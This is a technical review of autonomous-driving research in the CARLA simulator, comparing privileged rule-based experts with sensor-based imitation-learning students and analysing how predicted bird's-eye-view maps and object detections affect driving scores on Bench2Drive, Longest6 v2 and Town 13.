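1. It turns the route's target points, which can be 200 metres apart, into a line of points 10 centimetres apart, using a standard path-search algorithm called A*. Where an obstacle scenario blocks the lane, it shifts a short stretch of the line into the next lane.
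2. It forecasts the position of every other road user for the next two seconds, in steps of 0.05 seconds. It assumes that drivers keep their current steering, throttle and brake, and that pedestrians keep their speed.
3. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model to calculate a safe speed for each vehicle, pedestrian, red light or stop sign on the path ahead, and proposes the lowest of these speeds.
4. It simulates its own car at the proposed speed for the same two seconds. If the car's bounding box would overlap another road user's, it sets the target speed to zero.
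5. A PID controller steers towards a point on the path between 2.4 and 10.5 metres ahead, depending on speed, and a linear formula sets the throttle and brake.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and a car is coming out of a side street 14 metres ahead. The car is 7 metres from the ego vehicle's lane and moving at 5 metres per second. Both would reach the same spot in 1.4 seconds, so their predicted boxes overlap and PDM-Lite brakes.

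This check works well because the boxes and speeds are exact. PDM-Lite also has information that even perfect perception could not supply. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues point out in *CaRL* (2025) that it reads the type and settings of upcoming scenarios from the Leaderboard's software and has special rules for some of them. They regard it more as a tool for labelling training data than as a realistic planner.

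### How TransFuser v6 gets from sensors to a plan

TransFuser v6 has to drive similarly without any of those readings. Separate networks process the camera images and the LiDAR points, exchanging information along the way. They produce a grid of tokens, each a list of numbers describing one part of the scene as seen from above. The grid is 8 by 8 in TransFuser++, which *LEAD* calls TransFuser v5.

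Four radar units each supply 75 detections per frame, and a small network condenses them into features for individual objects. These features go directly to the planning part of the model, along with the scene tokens, the car's own status and the target points.

The planning part is a transformer decoder, a network that learns which tokens to use for each output. It produces a path and a target speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake.

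The design has no separate step for forecasting traffic or checking for overlaps. If the network brakes for the car from the side street, it does so because similar scenes in its training data had a low target speed. TransFuser v6 learned from 73 hours of the LEAD expert's driving.

### Why longer routes widen the gap

A Bench2Drive route has one scenario, while a Town 13 route has about 93. To see how agents handled these scenarios one at a time, Zimmerlin and colleagues cut the long Town 13 routes into short ones and selected 400 that covered 36 scenario types. On these, PDM-Lite achieved a driving score of 99, compared with 85 for TransFuser++, which had not trained in Town 13.

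An agent that keeps 99% of its score in an average scenario would keep 0.99⁹³, or 39%, after 93 independent scenarios. PDM-Lite scored close to that on the long routes, at 36.3. The match is partly luck, because the 99 is rounded, and true values between 98.5 and 99.5 would give 25 to 63. An agent that keeps 85% per scenario would have almost nothing left after 93. TransFuser++ completed half of the distance on the long routes on average and scored 1.08. A 14-point gap on single scenarios therefore becomes a more than thirtyfold gap on the long routes.

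The Town 13 test combines two difficulties, long routes and unfamiliar surroundings. The driving scores of TransFuser++ help to separate them.

| | Short routes | Long routes |
|---|---|---|
| Town included in training | 84 (Bench2Drive) | 0.96 (Town 13) |
| Town left out of training | 85 (Town 13, cut up) | 1.08 (Town 13) |

Route length accounts for nearly all of the fall in driving score. The comparison between the rows is less exact because the short routes differ and the Bench2Drive result comes from an enhanced version of the agent. On the long routes, the driving score is too close to zero to show the effect of an unfamiliar town.

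TransFuser v6's normalised driving score, which adjusts for distance, was 14.65 on the long routes when its training data included Town 13 and 4.04 when it didn't. Its route completion fell from 71.8% to 39.7%.

Difficulty recognising objects on unfamiliar streets can't be the whole explanation, because a privileged planner that reads the true positions of all objects also did worse. *PlanT 2.0* reports that this planner's normalised score fell by more than half, from 28.6 to 13.4, when it was trained without data from Town 13. Some of that fall may come from less varied training data, since Town 13 made up almost 40% of the original dataset and the developers filled the gap by repeating examples from other towns.

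Weaknesses that don't show on short routes can appear on routes of only two kilometres. On Bench2Drive's short routes, HiP-AD scores 86.8 and TransFuser++ scores 83.5. On the longer routes of Longest6 v2, HiP-AD scores only 7 and TransFuser++ scores 23. The training data for both models included the test towns, but HiP-AD's data was designed for Bench2Drive, so its low score on Longest6 v2 may be due to unfamiliar tasks as well as longer routes.

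*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona et al., 2025) tested eight planners with the Leaderboard 2.1 formula and concluded that privileged information helps most on long drives. On whole routes, the three best privileged planners scored between 72.0 and 75.1, while TransFuser++ scored 53.6. On single scenarios, TransFuser++ scored highest at 55.9, ahead of PDM-Lite at 53.1.

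Their detailed results support this conclusion less well. TransFuser++ completed just 4.6% of the distance on the Longest6 routes, but 70% in *LEAD*'s test on Longest6 v2. The 4.6% figure looks more like the result of a technical fault, or of an older version of the agent, than a normal result. Without the Longest6 routes, its average would be 70.6, against 74.7 for PDM-Lite.

The single-scenario scores are also odd, since PDM-Lite gets 97 to 99 on such routes elsewhere. In the scenario where another vehicle runs a red light, seven of the eight planners stopped between 13.5% and 15% of the way along the route, so something in the test may have ended those drives.

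### What the expert knows and the student does not

Nguyen and colleagues argue that much of the gap arises because experts demonstrate driving that a student cannot learn from its sensors. They identify three mismatches between the expert PDM-Lite and its students.

PDM-Lite reacts to road users that the student can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, a mismatch called visibility asymmetry. The LEAD expert ignores road users outside the student's camera view, and how far it sees depends on the weather and the time of day. It responds only to traffic lights that the camera would capture. Speed-limit signs are often out of view, so the expert drives no faster than nearby traffic even where the limit is higher.

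PDM-Lite is also given the exact speed of all other road users, which lets it pass through narrow gaps, while a student has to estimate those speeds (uncertainty asymmetry). If the student estimated the speed of the car from the side street at 3.5 metres per second instead of 5, it would predict that it could clear the junction before the car arrived. The LEAD expert therefore keeps larger margins. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

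The last mismatch, called intent asymmetry, is in the route information each agent receives. PDM-Lite follows a route with a point every 10 centimetres, while the student, TransFuser++, gets a single target point that may be far ahead. If that point lies in the next lane, it doesn't specify where the student should change lanes.

Students trained with a single target point often learn to steer straight at it. This usually works because the expert's path nearly always leads to the target, and it helps a car that has drifted off course return. The shortcut fails when the direct way is unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues saw TransFuser++ steer sharply towards targets in an adjacent lane regardless of traffic, and towards targets inside obstacles. When the target was very far away, or behind the car in a roundabout, the model sometimes failed to plan a coherent path.

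They traced part of this reliance to where the target point entered the network. TransFuser++ predicted a path from the scene, then passed it through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that adjusted the path using the target point. The GRU had only 64 internal units, too few to balance the target point against the traffic, so the target point dominated. The target speed came from another part of the network that never received the target point. A car that had left its route could therefore steer hard towards the target point without slowing down.

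TransFuser v6 represents the target point as a token alongside the scene tokens, so the network can process them together. It also receives three target points (the previous, current and next) and switches to the next point earlier.

### What each change gained

Nguyen and colleagues added these changes one after another. The table gives driving scores, with the standard deviation across three trained networks.

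| Agent | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with PDM-Lite's data | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| Same network with the LEAD expert's data | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| GRU removed, target point as a token | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |
| More data and sensors (final version) | 62 ± 1 | 95.2 ± 0.3 |

Switching the training data from PDM-Lite's to the LEAD expert's produced the largest gain of any single change. The student's score on Longest6 v2 rose by half, even though the network, the dataset size and the places covered stayed the same. Both experts score 73 on that benchmark, so an expert's own score is a poor guide to how well a student trained on its data will drive.

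The experiment can't show whether hidden objects or exact speeds mattered more, because both changed at once in the LEAD expert. Using three target points clearly helps on Bench2Drive, but the gain on Longest6 v2 is within the normal variation.

Zimmerlin had earlier given TransFuser++ two target points instead of one, and its score fell from 84.8 to 82.2. He trained only one such network, so the drop may be due to chance. He also supplied the target points earlier in the network, again without a gain. *LEAD* attributes such results to how and where the network received the extra points. This is plausible, because *LEAD*'s own network no longer had the GRU when the extra points helped.

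The first three changes raised the Longest6 v2 score from 22.5 to 42, about half of the total rise. The rest came with more varied training data and better sensors. In a separate comparison of sensors, a smaller version of TransFuser v6 with cameras all round scored 43 on Longest6 v2. Adding either LiDAR or radar raised this to 52, and adding both raised it to 54. On Bench2Drive, the same additions raised the score by only about three points. Cameras measure distance poorly compared with LiDAR and radar, so misjudged distances probably explain some of the gap between camera-based agents and those given true positions.

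### Teaching a student to brake

A year before *LEAD*, Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the way an expert brakes affects how many pedestrians its student hits. Their expert, PDM-Lite, originally slowed early for pedestrians who were still behind a parked vehicle. The team adjusted its settings so that it kept its speed longer, then braked sharply and stopped about 4 metres from a pedestrian who was by then clearly visible. For example, they cut the time gap it keeps to pedestrians from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds, which at 10 metres per second reduces that part of the safety distance from 5 metres to 1.

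They report that students trained on the new data had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions, while the expert's own collision rate stayed the same. Zimmerlin's thesis gives a much smaller effect for what appears to be the same change. Pedestrian collisions fell 35%, from 0.31 to 0.20 per kilometre, and the driving score rose from 78.9 to 84.8. The thesis figure is safer to use because the thesis gives the collision rates, averaged over three networks. That improvement may not be due to braking alone, since the new expert also drove more slowly on free roads, at 72% of the speed limit instead of 80%.

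*LEAD*'s expert is more cautious and Zimmerlin's brakes later, but both brake when the student can also see a reason to. At night, however, even Zimmerlin's adjusted expert could react to a pedestrian before the headlights reached them. In one recorded failure, the student had not slowed down by the time the pedestrian became visible. It had never learned to make the emergency stop it then needed, because the expert's early braking had always avoided that situation.

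A programming error in PDM-Lite had a similar effect. When the expert predicted a collision, it set its target speed to zero only in every second frame. This was enough to stop the expert's car, but the student's training data paired nearly identical scenes with target speeds that alternated between zero and full speed, and the student learned to drive at a moderate speed. Correcting the error did not change the expert's scores but was critical for the student.

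Giving a sensor-based agent better information doesn't always help. Zimmerlin added the true velocities of other road users to the LiDAR input of TransFuser++. Pedestrian collisions fell to 0.04 per kilometre, but vehicle collisions, which he had hoped to reduce, rose from 1.69 to 1.94, and the driving score fell by two points. He suspects that the network failed to connect these velocities with its own future path, or learned misleading patterns from the new data.

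### Where the student still fails

Bench2Drive's skill scores show in which situations the expert, PDM-Lite, and the student, TransFuser v6, differ. Zimmerlin and colleagues report the scores for PDM-Lite, and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* reports those for TransFuser v6.

| Skill | PDM-Lite | TransFuser v6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 88.8% | 72.5% | −16.3 |
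| Overtaking | 93.3% | 97.8% | +4.4 |
| Emergency brake | 98.3% | 91.7% | −6.7 |
| Give way | 90.0% | 40.0% | −50.0 |
| Traffic sign | 93.7% | 89.5% | −4.2 |

The largest difference, for giving way, is only five routes, and the sensors probably explain it. TransFuser++, which also scored 40% on this skill, failed to yield to emergency vehicles approaching from behind because it had no rear camera, and LiDAR can't distinguish an ambulance from an ordinary van. The best version of TransFuser v6 also has cameras only at the front. Merging also requires attention to traffic behind and beside the car, which may be why the student does worse there.

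Other failures occur even though the sensors have captured what the agent needs. TransFuser++ often pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a construction site and then stayed there, sometimes until it hit an oncoming car. It planned to return while the traffic cones were in the camera image, but dropped the plan once they left the image. The LiDAR could still detect the cones, but the network had learned to rely on the camera.

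### Why the gap is not a measure of perception alone

PDM-Lite and TransFuser v6 differ in more than their inputs. PDM-Lite applies rules that programmers wrote for these scenarios, while TransFuser v6 is a network that imitates recorded driving, so comparing their scores can't show how much of the gap comes from having to perceive the scene.

The planner from *PlanT 2.0* has the true state of the scene, like PDM-Lite, but learned by imitation, like TransFuser v6. On Bench2Drive, it has a driving score of 92.4 and a success rate of 83.8%, both below TransFuser v6's. On Longest6 v2, it scores 74.7, almost 13 points above TransFuser v6 and slightly above PDM-Lite, its teacher.

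In Town 13, with no training data from that town, the normalised scores are 58.5 for PDM-Lite, 13.4 for PlanT 2.0 and 4.04 for TransFuser v6. PDM-Lite scores more than four times as much as PlanT 2.0, although both read true positions, and PlanT 2.0 scores about three times as much as TransFuser v6. If we take these ratios at face value, the planner contributes at least as much to the gap as the input does. This estimate is rough because PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser v6 learned from different datasets, and PDM-Lite's rules don't depend on training in a particular town.

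Tests with altered scenes show how a planner can fail even with perfect information. When Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz moved a building site to the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign, it drove straight on. When they placed the car closer to the obstacle than usual, it planned its usual gentle lane change, which would have caused a collision. It had memorised the expert's response to a familiar arrangement of cones without learning how to get around an object.

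CaRL, the agent that Jaeger and colleagues built, shows the effect of the planner even more clearly. It is a privileged agent that sees a ground-truth BEV and learned by trial and error. At each step of training, it received the reward

reward = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route the agent drove in that step. Each factor p falls below 1 while the agent breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and adds a further penalty, T, of 1. CaRL was trained on 300 million samples, about 30 times as many as earlier agents of this kind in CARLA.

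In the eight-agent comparison by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, CaRL had a Bench2Drive driving score of 81.8, lower than three sensor-based agents, SparseDriveV2, SimLingo and TransFuser v6. CaRL's training probably explains this, since cameras are not better than the true positions it receives. The version its developers describe trained on the seven scenario types in Longest6 v2, so most of Bench2Drive's 44 would have been new to it. On Longest6 v2, CaRL scores 64, two points above TransFuser v6.

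Results for other privileged agents vary just as widely. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt two earlier ones, Roach and Think2Drive, and their versions scored 22 and 7 on Longest6 v2, far below TransFuser v6. Think2Drive was never released, so the rebuilt version may be worse than the original, which scored 91.85 on Bench2Drive. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, the best of five privileged planners, all trained on the benchmark's 950 clips, had a driving score of only 64.74 on Bench2Drive, about the same as several sensor-based agents. Two of the five received the scene as an overhead image, drawn differently for each, and one did substantially better than the other.

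A student can score higher than the privileged expert it learns from. PDM-Lite completes every Longest6 v2 route and hits almost no one, yet it loses 27 points. It averages 12.5 kilometres per hour, compared with 16.4 for CaRL, and commits about 4.5 times as many minimum-speed infractions as CaRL. It therefore loses some of those 27 points for driving slowly, and its 11-point lead over TransFuser v6 may understate how much more safely it drives.

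Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the gap that remains after their changes to imitation learning, because the student's small errors still accumulate as it drives. They suggest training it on its own driving in the simulator, with DAgger or with rewards, but did not test this. If they are right, part of the gap would persist even with perfect perception. Measuring that part would require running the same planner on both true and perceived inputs.

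## What happens when a planner built on perfect inputs is given perceived ones?

A planner built on perfect inputs can fail almost completely when given perceived ones, even on an empty road. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (2026), dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto trained a driving policy on ground-truth bird's-eye-view maps in CARLA, then ran it unchanged on maps that networks had predicted from camera images. The policy finished all ten test drives without an infraction when it used the true maps, but 49 of 50 drives ended in an infraction when it used maps from five different networks.

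### An empty town and a predicted map

The policy takes the car's speed, its previous commands and a top-down image with three layers (the road surface, the planned route and the lane boundaries), and it outputs steering and acceleration. Four of the five networks are cross-view transformers (CVTs), which combine several camera images into one top-down map. The newer CVTs use four cameras and a rough sketch of the route.

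The test had no other vehicles or pedestrians, and the traffic lights were off. Each drive ended at the destination or at the first infraction. The results therefore measure steering along a route, but not the ability to avoid collisions with other road users.

| Source of the map | Mean overlap with the true map, Town02 | Distance, Town02 | Distance, Town01 | Clean drives out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
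| Ground truth | 1 | 604 m | 598 m | 10 |
| CVT, six layers, rare manoeuvres weighted | 0.57 | 106 m | 261 m | 1 |
| CVT, six layers | 0.55 | 52 m | 151 m | 0 |
| CVT, six layers, smaller dataset | 0.45 | 28 m | 120 m | 0 |
| CVT, three layers | 0.67 | 27 m | 159 m | 0 |
| UNet, three layers | 0.56 | 22 m | 115 m | 0 |

The paper gives the route length as about 1,241 metres, in one place for each drive and in another "per town". A policy that completed every route should have covered that length, but the two distances with ground-truth inputs are only about 600 metres each. They add up to 1,202 metres, so 1,241 may be the total for both towns. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and it describes the distances both as accumulated and as averages.

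The distance driven with true maps is a better baseline because it covers the full routes, however the distances were calculated. The best network drove the car 44% of that distance in Town01, where it was trained, and 18% in Town02, which was new to it. The worst network drove it 4% of that distance in Town02.

The ranking of the five networks is much less certain than the gap between all of them and ground truth. The best network's lead in Town01 depends heavily on its one clean drive. If that route was average in length, the network's other four drives were only about a tenth longer than the three-layer CVT's.

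### Why average map accuracy misleads

The overlap in the table is intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure for predicted maps. It is the area that the predicted and true shapes share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. IoU ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). If a network draws a 3.5-metre-wide lane half a metre too far to the left, the shapes share 3 metres of a combined width of 4 metres, which gives an IoU of 0.75.

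In Town02, the network with the best mean IoU, 0.67, drove 27 metres, while another, with 0.57, drove 106. Across all five networks, the correlation there between mean IoU and distance driven was 0.02. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that averages like mean IoU are poor proxies for driving performance.

Five networks are too few to establish whether average IoU correlates with distance, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.89. In both towns, the three networks that predict six layers rank in the same order by IoU and by distance. The mismatch comes from the two older networks, which predict only three layers. Average IoU may still be useful for comparing versions of one design, but the planner drove badly with the three-layer CVT's maps even though they had the highest average IoU.

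Most of a route is straight road, but a car needs the map most at junctions and curves. Suppose 5% of frames show junctions and the rest show straight road. A network with an IoU of 0.70 on straight road and 0.10 at junctions averages 0.67. A network with an IoU of 0.57 everywhere has a lower average, but it may be the only one of the two whose map is accurate enough for the car to make a turn.

The two best networks had an average IoU of about 0.67 for the route layer on the test routes, but it fell to 0.16 for one and 0.09 for the other at a left turn in the east of Town02. Neither car made the turn. In Town01, both cars got round a curve where the route layer's IoU was 0.59 and 0.67. Dos Santos and colleagues identify the route layer as the main bottleneck.

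The best network was trained with extra weight on such places. Its developers estimated how common each combination of steering and throttle was in the training data, then weighted each example by the inverse of that frequency. If a combination from a sharp turn was ten times rarer than one from a straight road, each example of it counted ten times as much.

In other planning problems too, errors at a few decisive moments can matter more than the total error. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a toy task, unrelated to driving, in which an agent has a noisy belief about which goal is active. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes. Success depended on whether the belief was correct at the few points where the agent had to choose, which the total prediction error did not show.

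#### Pedestrians that barely appear on the map

The six-layer networks also predicted vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, although the policy never received those layers. In Town02, the IoU was at most 0.24 for vehicles, 0.03 for traffic lights and 0.0003 for pedestrians. A planner relying on these maps would have had almost no information about pedestrians.

Such a low IoU for pedestrians probably means that the networks hardly drew them at all. Pedestrians cover so few pixels that a network can leave them out and still match almost the entire map. Position errors are a less likely cause, although they lower IoU more for small objects. A half-metre error that leaves a lane with an IoU of 0.75 leaves a pedestrian half a metre wide with 0.

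Other methods can detect objects much better from camera images in CARLA. In *nuCarla*, Qiao, Cao and Liu (2025) trained detectors that output a box for each object instead of labelling areas of a map. The best of their four detectors had an average precision of 0.71 for pedestrians on familiar maps. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more real objects and adds fewer false ones. A box counts as correct if its centre is near enough to the true one, so the figure isn't comparable with an IoU. Across all six types of road user, the same detector's average precision fell from 0.81 on familiar maps to 0.58 on two new ones. Qiao and colleagues did not test whether a car could drive with these detections.

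### What changes when the route stays true

Two earlier studies gave the planner the true route and replaced other parts of the map. Both used Roach, the privileged agent that learned by trial and error on ground-truth BEVs.

*Privileged to Predicted* (Özsüer, Akgün and Güney, 2023) gave the Roach planner predicted road surface and lane lines, but kept ground truth for objects, the route and the zones where the car must stop for a light or sign. Roach's driving score fell from 77.8 to 72.9 out of 100, a small change given standard deviations of about 19 over three runs.

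This result looks like good news for predicted maps, but Roach was hardly using the layers that changed. Özsüer and colleagues noticed that it could drive even when the predicted roads and lanes were very poor. They trained a new version without those layers, and it scored 86.8, higher than the original. When they trained another version with a blurred marker for the next target point in place of the exact route, the score was 1.8, although everything else on the map was true. (The 86.8 comes with a route completion of 111%, so these scores can't follow the Leaderboard's rules exactly.)

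The small loss and the failures in the study by dos Santos and colleagues are therefore compatible. Both experiments replaced the road and lane layers, but only the policy that failed also relied on a predicted route.

The other study, *DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2023), connected Roach to a strong perception network that used four cameras and a LiDAR. The network predicted the lanes, road users and traffic lights, and the route was the only part of the map that still came from ground truth. The study tested the combination on Town05 Long, a set of CARLA routes with traffic, jaywalking pedestrians and drivers who run red lights.

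| Roach on Town05 Long | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth BEV | 74.2 | – | – |
| Predicted BEV, true route | 8.9 | 93.2% | 0.09 |

The car nearly always reached its destination because it still had an exact line to follow. But its infractions left it with only 9% of its score, about what would remain after four or five vehicle collisions per route. The predicted map had a mean IoU of 0.35 in unfamiliar scenes. Its cars and lanes were blurred or incomplete, and it could show a traffic light in the wrong colour.

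A low driving score can therefore result from different errors. The policy tested by dos Santos and colleagues left its path within a few hundred metres when it was given a wrong route. Roach, which had the true route but incorrect traffic information, kept driving but broke traffic rules.

### When detection scores do predict driving

Planners can also keep most of their driving performance with perceived inputs. PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, represents the scene as a short list of boxes for vehicles and route segments. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) tested it on the original Longest6 routes, first with true boxes and then with boxes from an off-the-shelf perception module. Its driving score fell from 81.4 to 57.7, and vehicle collisions rose from 0.31 to 0.97 per kilometre.

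Part of that loss came from a narrower view. The perception module detected vehicles only ahead of the car and up to 16 metres to each side, while the true boxes covered 30 metres in every direction. A version of PlanT with true boxes but no rear view scored 72.9. The missing rear view may explain eight or nine of the 24 points lost, although scores varied by five or six points between runs.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, used PlanT to test whether better detection leads to better driving. They trained eight types of LiDAR detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, which gave them 16 detectors of varying quality. Each detector supplied PlanT with the road users it detected on the 36 routes of Longest6, which total about 54 kilometres. The planner, tracking and controller stayed the same, and the simulator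 supplied the lanes and traffic lights.

The table shows how strongly each perception measure correlated with driving performance across the 16 detectors. A value of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The table gives absolute values because better detection went with higher driving scores and fewer collisions.

| Measure of perception | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
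|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The nuScenes detection score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Schreier and colleagues also tried giving nearby objects more weight, since a missed car just ahead is more dangerous than one far away. This raised the correlation between average precision and collisions from 0.903 to 0.955, but weakened the correlation with the driving score, because the weighting favours cautious agents that complete less of the route.

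The last measure compares the path PlanT plans from detected objects with the path it plans from true ones. It predicted driving performance worst of the three, even though it ignores detection errors that don't affect the plan. This may be because it averages over all frames and so gives little weight to the few in which a wrong plan causes a crash.

With only 16 detectors, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.85 is roughly 0.62 to 0.95, and the real uncertainty is larger because the detectors are related in pairs. The correlation is good evidence that detection quality matters for PlanT's driving, but not that the nuScenes score is a better predictor than average precision. The practical advantage of detection scores is speed, since calculating them took about four minutes and driving the 36 routes took three days.

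#### Why the two results can both be right

Schreier and colleagues found that perception scores are a good predictor of driving performance, while dos Santos and colleagues found that they are a poor one. The two studies differ in what the planner had to take from perception. PlanT, the planner in the Schreier study, always had the true lanes and traffic lights, so detection errors could make it hit a car but not miss a turn. The policy in the 2026 dos Santos study had to get its route from a predicted map, and a single badly predicted junction ended the drive.

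The studies also measured perception in different situations. Schreier and colleagues calculated their detection scores from logs of the same drives that produced the driving scores, so if an agent swerved and its detector then missed a car, the miss lowered the detection score too. The IoUs of 0.67 and 0.57 come from a separate test set. On the routes the policy had to drive in Town02, the same two networks' IoUs were much closer, at 0.68 and 0.64. A detection score published for a fixed dataset may therefore predict driving less well than the correlations of 0.85 and 0.91 suggest.

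PlanT also had some protection from brief errors. It received an object only after the tracker had followed that object for four frames in a row, so a false detection that lasted one frame never affected the plan.

### Real camera detections in recorded traffic

In a November 2026 experiment, *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues recorded 51 minutes of downtown driving and had two planners drive 16-second stretches of it in simulation. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner is a neural network. Each planner received either the true objects within the cameras' view or the objects a detector found in the real camera images. Other road users moved as they had in the recording.

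They tested three detectors, first as released and then after adjusting each to the new cameras. The table gives the share of stretches that each planner drove without being at fault in a collision, leaving the road, breaking a rule or stalling. The share with an at-fault collision is in brackets.

| Source of the objects | Average precision, vehicles | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
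| Ground truth | – | 89.7% (6.9%) | 56.8% (29.5%) |
| StreamPETR, as released | 0.03 | 71.4% (25.8%) | 48.0% (38.3%) |
| StreamPETR, adjusted | 0.45 | 79.9% (15.2%) | 60.7% (25.8%) |
| Sparse4D, as released | 0.35 | 79.9% (17.0%) | 56.1% (31.0%) |
| Sparse4D, adjusted | 0.45 | 80.5% (15.2%) | 58.0% (27.3%) |
| Autoware's detector, as released | 0.20 | 76.3% (19.9%) | 59.4% (26.9%) |
| Autoware's detector, adjusted | 0.41 | 82.4% (12.7%) | 58.9% (27.2%) |

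When PDM-Closed was given the best detections instead of true objects, its success rate fell by only about seven points. The loss looks small partly because most stretches needed little reaction to other vehicles. Even with the unadjusted StreamPETR detector, which found almost nothing, PDM-Closed still succeeded 71% of the time. The effect is clearer in the collision rate, which almost doubled from 6.9% to 12.7% even with the best detections.

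Diffusion Planner did slightly better with four of the six sets of detections than with ground-truth inputs. This doesn't mean that detection errors help, because the planner failed on more than 40% of the stretches of driving even with ground-truth inputs. Its own planning limited the result, as Zhu and colleagues note, and testing with a weak planner can make perception look less important than it is.

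The choice of planner also affects how well detection scores predict driving. Across the six sets of detections, average precision correlates with success at 0.95 for PDM-Closed and 0.80 for Diffusion Planner. Excluding the detector that found almost nothing lowers the correlations to 0.81 and 0.09. For Diffusion Planner, average precision distinguished that detector from the working ones but did not help identify the best of them. Schreier and colleagues had warned that their results might depend on PlanT, the only planner they tested.

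### How small errors become failed drives

A planner trained on ground truth gets no examples of perception errors. Any road shown as empty on its training maps is empty, so the planner learns that it can drive there. Suppose the perception network misses the oncoming car on our street for half a second while the ego vehicle is pulling out to pass the parked van. The planner receives a map that shows a clear lane, so it keeps pulling out. Its training did not require it to learn that a car detected a moment ago is probably still there.

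Jia and colleagues blame this mismatch for much of Roach's collapse, and their further experiments support this explanation. They trained the perception network to predict the output of one of Roach's internal layers instead of the map, and passed that prediction to the rest of the frozen planner. The deeper the layer they replaced, the better the car drove. The driving score was 8.9 with a predicted map, 16.0 with a predicted output for Roach's second convolutional layer, and 36.9 with one for the sixth. They suspect that errors accumulate through the planner's layers, so skipping some layers limits the errors.

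Driving in a closed loop adds to the problem, because the planner's mistakes change what the cameras see. Özsüer and colleagues trained their map network on 20 hours of mostly competent driving, with only small disturbances. The network failed much more severely when an agent in training strayed into unusual positions than it had on recorded data. Standard ways of varying the training images did not solve this.

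A simple model shows why this feedback matters. Suppose a network misplaces the route by b metres when the car is in the middle of its lane, and by a further g metres for every metre that the car is off-centre. If the car always steers onto the predicted route, an offset of x metres leads to a new offset of

b + g × x

When g is below 1, the car settles at an offset of b / (1 − g). If b is 10 centimetres, a g of 0.5 leaves the car 20 centimetres from the centre, which is harmless, but a g of 0.9 leaves it a metre away, with its wheels over the line. If g is 1 or more, the offset keeps growing until the car leaves the road.

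A test on recordings from the middle of the lane measures only b, so two networks can be equally accurate on it and drive very differently because of g. This may be what happened to the three-layer CVT, whose training data came from undisturbed driving. For the new dataset, dos Santos and colleagues disturbed the steering and throttle, sometimes enough to push the car into the opposite lane or off the road, so that the networks would learn what a street looks like from there. They think this is the main reason both networks trained on that data got round a curve where the three-layer CVT failed. But the new dataset was also about ten times as large, so they can't separate the effect of the disturbances from the effect of the extra data.

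The test by Zhu and colleagues lacked this kind of feedback because their detectors processed images from the original drive. Wherever a planner steered, the next detections still came from the human driver's position. The results may therefore understate the loss that the same detectors would cause in a car steered by the planner.

Some of the lost performance can be recovered without better sensors. Jia and colleagues froze Roach's weights and inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, between its layers. The adapters learned to turn the signals produced by a predicted map into those that a true map would have produced. Using only the predicted map, the adapters raised the driving score from 8.9 to 34.8. The score reached 61.7 when the adapters also used the perception network's own features, which contain details that the map leaves out.

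The adapters were also trained on hand-written safety rules that Roach lacked, and without that training the score was 47.1. Even so, the score rose from Roach's 8.9 to 34.8 with the same faulty map. The map still contained useful information about the street, but a planner trained only on perfect maps could not use it.

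## Does the gap remain when the planner is trained on perceived inputs?

A planner trained on perceived inputs may score only a few points below one given ground-truth inputs. The main evidence comes from *Bench2Drive-Plan*, which took PLUTO, a planner designed for ground-truth inputs, and trained a version of it on features that a network extracts from camera images. The driving score fell from 64.74 to 61.37. By contrast, Roach, which was trained only on ground-truth maps, lost 65 points when given predicted ones.

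The paper concludes that ground-truth inputs "do not confer a large inherent performance advantage over learned perception". This seems right for the planners it tested. It is much less certain for good planners, because PLUTO fails on almost two thirds of the routes even when it is given the exact position of everything around it.

### Five planners with true inputs

Researchers usually test privileged planners on nuPlan and sensor-based agents on Bench2Drive, which makes the two hard to compare. *Bench2Drive-Plan* runs five privileged planners on Bench2Drive's 220 routes, with the official controller and scoring. All five were trained on the official set of 950 clips.

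| Planner | How it receives the true scene | DS | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | Coordinates of objects and lanes, with candidate paths along the route | 64.74 | 35.91% |
| Diffusion Planner | Coordinates of objects and lanes | 58.78 | 26.36% |
| InstructDriver | A written description, which a language model reads | 57.16 | 24.09% |
| BEV-RGB | A colour image of the scene from above | 51.10 | 21.36% |
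| BEV-Mask | 38 black-and-white layers showing the scene from above | 41.30 | 13.64% |

In the same comparison, SimLingo and HiP-AD scored 85.07 and 86.77 with cameras alone. DriveTransformer, another camera-based agent, succeeded on 79 of 220 routes, the same number as PLUTO.

The simulator's own record is at least as informative as camera input. The best possible planner would do at least as well with exact positions, since it could ignore the extra precision. The five planners must therefore be losing points through their design, training or the way the software carries out their plans.

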